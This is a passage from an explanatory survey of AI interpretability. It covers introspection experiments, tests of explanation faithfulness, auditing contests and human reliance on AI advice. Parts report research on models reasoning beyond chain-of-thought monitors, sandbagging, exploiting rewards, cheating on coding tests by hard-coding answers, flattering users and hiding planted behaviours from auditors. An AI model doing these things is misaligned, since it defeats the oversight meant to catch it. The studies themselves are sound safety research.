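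Fewer influences will meet that condition as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, and they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor. METR's reassuring figures come from 2025 models, which needed to write down much more of their reasoning.

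### Asking a model about its internal state

To check a model's report on its own state, researchers need to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore added a known concept to a Claude model's activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected anything.

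To succeed, the model had to answer yes and name the concept before using the word in any other way, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey planted the pattern at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect a thought, and neither did the other commercial Claude models. The patterns did not increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions, so they were not just making it agree with everything.

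A correct report is therefore good evidence in this setting, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that no concept was planted. If a researcher plants a concept in half of the trials, a trial without a correct report still has a 44% chance of containing a planted concept. After Lindsey planted "ocean", the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

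*Latent Introspection* (2026) removes the planted pattern before asking the question and has the model pick a number from a freshly shuffled list of concepts. This guards against the possibility that the pattern only pushes the model towards saying a particular word. Planted concepts shifted the models' reports by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same strength. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a planted change.

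Other states seem to go unreported. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour, and they could still detect it in the model's activations at the point where it formed its answer. The model learned to name the state without error when trained to do so, but otherwise it reported pain no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Success with "dust" is therefore no reason to expect a model to report reliably whether it took an applicant's age into account.

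Lindsey also showed that planting a state in a model can make it give a false account of its own behaviour. When he inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, Claude Opus 4.1 called it an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when he also planted the pattern for "bread" before that point.

### People also give false reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described something similar in people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Position acted much like the hint in a hint test, since none of the shoppers gave it as a reason and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

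Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out a plausible cause for their behaviour instead of observing the real one. In several of their experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation suggested the same causes as the participants. *Latent Introspection* applies a related standard to models, counting a report as introspective only if someone without special access could not have produced it.

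The experiment gives us a reason to trust the shoppers less, but it doesn't justify accepting a model's reasons just because they are as reliable as a person's. Where the stakes are high, people already look for other evidence, such as a loan officer's record of decisions. With a model, a lender can also change only the applicant's sex, have the model judge the application again, and repeat this test thousands of times. The same test wouldn't work on a loan officer, who can't be made to forget the first application. It is fair to ask for better evidence from models when it is so easy to get.

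Verbal reasons can still be useful despite the experiment's result. A model's text is more informative when the model needs it to reach an answer, much as people who work out a sum on paper can usually say how they got the result. A stated reason can also justify a decision that it did not cause. If a letter says that an applicant's income exceeds their debt by too little, anyone can check the figures and argue about the rule.

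### Cars that explain their driving

Some driving systems produce sentences such as "Slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross". If a language model writes the sentence after the software has chosen to brake, the sentence is a justification and cannot have caused the braking. The sentence may be a cause if the software writes it first and uses it to plan. But the planner normally receives the camera images too, and may brake because of them regardless of the sentence.

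When a self-driving car's explanation for braking mentions a pedestrian, engineers can use a simulator to test whether the explanation affects the braking. They can keep the images the same and edit the explanation so that it no longer mentions the pedestrian. If the car brakes just as hard, the explanation was not causing the braking. They can also remove only the pedestrian from the images and see whether the car still brakes and still produces the same explanation.

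Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its decision. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 17 of the 27 papers it examined on autonomous systems using chains of thought treated the text as a way to interpret the system, compared with about a quarter of all papers using chains of thought. Emergency braking leaves almost no time for written reasoning, so an explanation of it is more likely to be written after the decision than an explanation of choosing a route around a closed road.

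## Testing whether an explanation is true of the network

Researchers can test a car's explanation experimentally by editing it and checking whether the car still brakes. Attributions, features and circuits also need testing, because an explanation can match all of a network's outputs and still describe the wrong computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

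This account of the loan network is faithful only in its behaviour:

a = income − debt
b = income − 2 × debt + 2
score = the smaller of a and b

This explanation is wrong about the network, which never computes b. Applicants with inputs (3, 1) and (2, 0) both give the two neurons activations of 2 and 0, although b is 3 for one applicant and 4 for the other, so nothing in the hidden layer can represent b. The explanation still sounds like a sensible policy, in which the lender calculates two margins and uses the stricter one. It also gives the right score for every applicant who earns at least as much as they owe, so comparing scores for these applicants would never reveal the mistake. For example, an income of 6 and a debt of 3 give a = 3, b = 2 and the correct score of 2.

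### Randomising the network

The weakest test checks only whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, redrawing the map each time. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on shuffled diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the network connects scans with diagnoses.

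Plain gradients passed the test. Guided Backprop, which calculates gradients but discards the negative values at each ReLU, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. People expect a classifier to rely on the object, so an outline of it seems convincing.

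After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, although the signs of the attributions had lost all relation to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began. The formula partly explains why the shape survived, because it multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so a map of a white digit on a black background always has the shape of the digit.

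Passing this test proves little. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would draw a different map for every network. Integrated gradients do depend on the weights, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies to them.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activations of copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were ones that activated the feature.

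For the largest model tested, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the random versions did worse than the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

Features of a random network can be interpretable because random weights still turn a given token into a fairly consistent pattern of activations. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that responds to a single rare word, such as "serendipitous". The description "the word 'serendipitous'" is accurate, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned, since a random network hasn't been trained. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve, or even strengthen, a sparse structure that language already has, but they leave open which of these explains their results.

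In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, while in the random models they still responded to one or a few tokens. The average score did not reflect this difference, so a high score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The researchers don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models, and they tested only one family of models on one collection of text. Earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random networks in a one-layer transformer and in models that play board games.

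### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If there are 10,000 places and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond even when none do.

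*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers make comparable mistakes and should compare their results with those from a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism in question. They would apply the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

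A low p means a random network would rarely do so well. With 20 random versions, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper tries this on linear probes for BERT, an older language model, to measure what the trained layers add. At every layer of the trained model, probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative did better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the tokens themselves ("dog" is usually a noun) and remains after passing through random layers.

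The result depends on which parts researchers randomise. In a small Pythia model, a probe on the embeddings of place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would have attributed this information to the later layers, so the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. By the end of the model, probes on the trained layers predicted location significantly better than probes on the random ones, which shows that the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

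### Deleting the parts that matter

If a part of the network matters to an output, deleting it should usually change that output. This is a stronger test than randomisation because it targets the parts identified in the explanation. But it can miss a part that matters if the network has another way to reach the same result.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a very small system, adapted here to lending. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each output 1 if an applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not, and the network refuses the loan if either outputs 1. Deleting either neuron alone changes no decisions, so someone who deletes one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Someone who looks for a circuit that reproduces the decisions on its own could report A, B or both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no general preference for simplicity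 can break the tie because the two are interchangeable.

We can decide between the explanations by setting the neurons by hand. If we set B to 1 for an applicant with no missed payments, the network refuses the loan. The explanation that includes only A wrongly predicts that this will have no effect. The explanation that includes only B fails in the same way when we set A to 1, so only the explanation that includes both neurons remains.

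Real language models have such backups too, so when researchers delete one part, others sometimes compensate. Deletion can also mislead in the opposite direction. When Drori deleted most of a sparse model, what remained could do a nonsense task that the full model had apparently never learned.

### Predicting the result of an intervention

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. The theory requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The description is faithful if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

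Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a predicted result. For example, the proposed algorithm might be "score = margin − penalty", where the margin corresponds to h1 and the penalty to h2. Suppose the applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 3 is given the penalty of someone with the same income but a debt of 1. The algorithm then predicts a score of 3 − 0 = 3, and patching h2 in the network also gives 3. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same score. It can fall below 100%, so Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

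The result depends heavily on which mappings researchers allow. They can require each variable to correspond to its own neurons or allow it to correspond to a direction among the activations, but the definition also permits far more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if mappings are unrestricted, essentially any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that does the task.

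Their proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. The loan network doesn't meet the first condition, since the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 0) produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models come close to meeting both. If the activations identify the input exactly, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give the same output. The agreement then comes from the mapping and shows nothing about how the network works.

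They also tested this on language models. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the name accordingly. With complicated mappings, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear mappings, accuracy followed the models' real ability much more closely.

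Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear mappings but admit that they cannot justify the choice formally. A linear mapping will also miss anything a network stores non-linearly. Testing on unfamiliar inputs is a practical safeguard. The complicated mapping failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, so an explanation that has passed only on familiar inputs deserves little trust.

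### Many explanations of one network

Even with strict mappings, several incompatible explanations can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They could interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 ways.

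They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so the stronger test did not show which algorithm the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

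All these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not affect large language models, but they say someone would then have to show why it disappears. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. A lender that only wants to predict its model's decisions can use any accurate explanation. But an engineer who wants to remove a bias has to know where to make the change, and two circuits in different places would imply different repairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may be right that each model has a single ideal explanation, but these tests would not identify it.

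*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanation as statistical inference. Researchers would first fix the questions they want an explanation to answer, the class of explanations they will consider, and a measure of error D. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives)

and the best explanation is the one with the lowest error. In the missed-payment example, if the only question is what the network decides for each applicant, the circuits A, B and A-with-B all have an error of zero. Adding questions about what happens when someone sets each neuron by hand leaves only A-with-B.

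When several explanations remain tied, the paper recommends that researchers report all of them, not just the one their software found. It also recommends reporting the best explanation's error, how much the result varies between samples and random seeds, and how the explanation compares with a null model. More data makes the estimates more precise but can't break a tie between explanations that answer every chosen question equally well. To break that tie, researchers have to ask more questions or narrow the class of explanations.

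The paper concedes that researchers could still choose the questions or the class to favour an explanation they like. Its rules would only require them to disclose the choice. It also exempts exploratory work, which is sensible because a researcher who notices something odd in a network often can't say in advance what question the observation will answer.

### Finding a planted flaw

Researchers normally have no independent knowledge of how a trained network works, so they can't check an explanation against the truth. They can create a known answer to check against by planting something themselves, as in the hint tests of written reasoning. In an auditing contest, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what the flaw is.

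Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe two such contests from 2025. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. In the other, some models deliberately did badly on tests, which is known as sandbagging, and the searching team could not identify them from their outputs alone. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising on these models. But they tried those methods only after the contest, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, and they warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have won it. They also could not estimate detection rates, because the contest had only ten models and one searching team.

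People can't repeat a contest once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent interpretability tools and chat access to the model with the hidden objective. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

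AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

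With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, another model wrote varied openings, and the audited model continued them as raw text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the activations helped on average only with the models that were easiest to audit.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of tools that use internals, compared with chat alone |
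|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Weaker | Less than 1 point of difference |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Some successes don't show up in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance suggested a subject to ask about. With better prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

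An agent can have a low success rate even when its tool gives accurate information. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The autoencoder correctly found features for programming-contest problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In other cases the tool itself was at fault. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

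Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow training leaves distinctive traces in a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent compared activations from before and after such training, and identified what the training was about much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Shone and Dunlap also succeeded by comparing neurons before and after training. A company can usually make that comparison for its own models, but an outside auditor can do so only if the company provides the earlier version.

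## What explanations do to the people who receive them

An explanation can accurately describe a network without helping the person who reads it. One of the auditing agents in AuditBench had an accurate clue from a sparse autoencoder and still asked the wrong questions. To test how explanations affect people, researchers give them an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation, and record what they do with it. In most of these experiments, people receive a model's recommendation and make the final decision, as a loan officer might.

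### What the experiments measure

Some researchers ask participants how much they trust the AI, while others ask them to predict its output, count how often they follow its advice, or measure how accurate the final decisions are. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave another unchanged or worse.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose a loan officer gets a model's advice on 100 applications, and the advice is right for 80 of them.

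| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80) | 72 (appropriate) | 8 (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong (20) | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (appropriate) |

The officer follows 60% of the wrong advice and rejects 10% of the right advice. Because there are only two possible decisions, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so the officer is right in 80 of 100 cases, as often as the model. Now suppose an explanation makes the officer more willing to follow any advice, so that they accept 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. They are still right 80 times. Under-reliance has fallen from 10% to 5%, but over-reliance has risen from 60% to 80%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

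Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor. The trust people report also may not match their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in a language model's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface (by 0.44 standard deviations), but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

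### Readable models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 paid online workers estimated the prices of Manhattan apartments with help from a linear model. Some could see its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight input variables, but everyone saw the same apartments.

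People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown an eight-variable black box followed theirs, even though on ordinary apartments they would have done better, on average, by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it.

The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who couldn't. This happened in three of the four experiments. In the fourth, participants had written down their own estimates before they saw the model.

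Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment, they showed some people a warning about the unusual combination of rooms, and the clear model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. The researchers had found the model's weakness on this apartment by reading the weights, so the clear model did help people who were looking for a fault, though not those who were estimating prices.

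### Explanations and team accuracy

By 2020 several studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help about 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that made people follow the AI's advice more often would have raised their accuracy.

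Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase or argument prepared by one of the researchers.

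People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but showing them explanations along with the AI's confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the confidence score and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlighting. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by the researchers themselves were no better than LIME's on this measure, so poor explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

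*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalysed these data, pooling the groups with and without explanations. It compared the pooled results with those of an ideal team that takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and the person's own answer otherwise.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 38% |
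| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 36% |
| Law school questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 21% |

Across the three tasks, the AI got 23 items wrong, and people did worse on every one of those items with its help than without it.

### Making people think first

Perhaps people don't read explanations carefully. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people read them more carefully. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

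These hurdles reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% (d = 0.36), but they restored less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate explanations, 27% with a hurdle, and 49% with no AI. Over all the meals, the hurdles made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), presumably because they also led people to reject some good advice.

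Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, and participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction could easily pick ones that are less effective at reducing over-reliance.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think that people who accept bad advice are often making a reasonable choice about effort. Roughly,

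value of checking = chance that the advice is wrong × reward for catching the error − effort of checking

If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people gain nothing from it. This was nearly the case with Bansal's logic questions, where checking the argument meant working through the question anyway.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on mazes, in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

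In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. Following a highlighted line is much less work than searching a maze of that size. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") contain the same information but are tedious to follow, and they did no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted the wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.

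People also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents with the larger bonus and up to 0.2 cents with the smaller one. With a more accurate AI that is wrong one time in a hundred, checking is worth at most half a cent even with the 50-cent bonus, so people have little reason to look for the remaining errors.

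This is the best account of the mixed results so far, but mazes suit it unusually well. Anyone can confirm the exit by tracing an unbroken path to it, or see that the explanation has failed if the path goes through a wall. A loan officer who reads that income contributed +2.5 to a score and debt −0.5 has no such proof and would still have to judge whether the applicant will repay.

When people can't easily check an explanation, they may treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. In a price-classification task in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, explanations directly reduced the harmful use of advice, but indirectly increased it by raising participants' trust in the AI's competence and making them hold it more responsible for the outcome. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), greater trust and a feeling of better understanding partly accounted for people's increased over-reliance.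 The written directions in the maze study, however, didn't increase over-reliance, perhaps because Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed anything else that might inspire trust.

According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), experiments have found that plainly wrong explanations lower people's accuracy, especially among non-experts. In a task on architectural styles, people who had received such explanations also did worse when they later worked without the AI.

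### Answers from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional model whose answers came from GPT-4o. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and recorded how often participants agreed with the answer.

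| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. People often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most of a pilot group got wrong. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer without an explanation, compared with 28% after an answer with one.

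Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. This fits the verification account, since anyone can spot such a contradiction without knowing the answer. Newer models probably produce fewer such contradictions, so people would have this clue less often.

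Sources are only useful to people who read them, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may also have already been more careful. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly.

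The length of an explanation can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 people explanations in different styles. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What the combined evidence shows

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

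Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If they are right, human review will help least when the AI is better than its users, and most explanations do nothing to change that.

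Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the earlier analysis included groups that received this feedback. When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11).

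This makes sense, since people can learn from feedback which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might be responsible. Bansal's study is another reason for caution, because participants who learned the right answer after every question outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but did just as well when the AI gave no explanations.

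*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found in direct comparisons that adding explanations to AI advice improved task performance only slightly. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

Many of these experiments used paid online workers on tasks such as pricing apartments in a city they didn't know. The workers had only a few cents at stake and no relevant professional training. The AI was often simulated and was wrong far more often than a system anyone would buy. Theta, for example, was wrong half the time, and participants weren't told. The measured rates of over-reliance therefore can't be applied to a hospital or a bank, although the same mechanism might operate there.

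### Who benefits

The best evidence about expert users comes from medicine, where the gains are modest. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an explanation added (d = 0.29). With the explanation, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Other medical studies found no significant benefit from explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels behind it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, participants estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The AI's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7,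 and explanations added no significant improvement. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better to defer to it completely. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations improved performance in five of 13 medical studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

The evidence that explanations help developers consists mostly of individual successes. Caruana's team found the asthma effect by reading a curve, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a flaw in their own model by reading its weights. A developer can spend days on one model and test any suspicion on new data, so a check that would take too long for a doctor can be worthwhile for a developer. But Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding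 whether to deploy them.

People affected by a decision need something else from an explanation. A refused applicant has no advice to accept or reject, so over-reliance in this sense doesn't apply to them. The relevant outcomes are whether they notice a false entry in their file, contest a bad decision, or qualify next time, and experiments on advice can't measure these. The nearest evidence in the medical imaging review is a study of 118 people without medical expertise, who understood counterfactual explanations better than LIME's and were more satisfied with them. That agrees with Miller's finding that people want contrasts, but satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show that it would help someone get a wrong decision reversed.

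A regulator has more in common with the developer, since both examine a model for faults. A readable model lets a regulator see whether race is among the input variables without relying on the lender's account. But regulators might not notice a less obvious problem, such as a weight on postcode that has much the same effect as one on race. To test this, researchers could give regulators lenders' models, some with planted discrimination, and count how many of the discriminatory models they catch with and without explanations.

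## Tacit knowledge: can all competence be put into words?

Tacit knowledge is competence that its holder can exercise but cannot fully state. An experienced loan officer, for example, may sense that something is wrong with an application without being able to say what, and people often trust such judgement anyway. If a network's abilities are of this kind, the readable account that interpretability researchers are looking for may not exist, in which case nobody could give one to a loan officer or a regulator.

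### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but can't say how they do it. A cyclist balances through many small muscle movements, and can do so even with a completely wrong idea of what they are.

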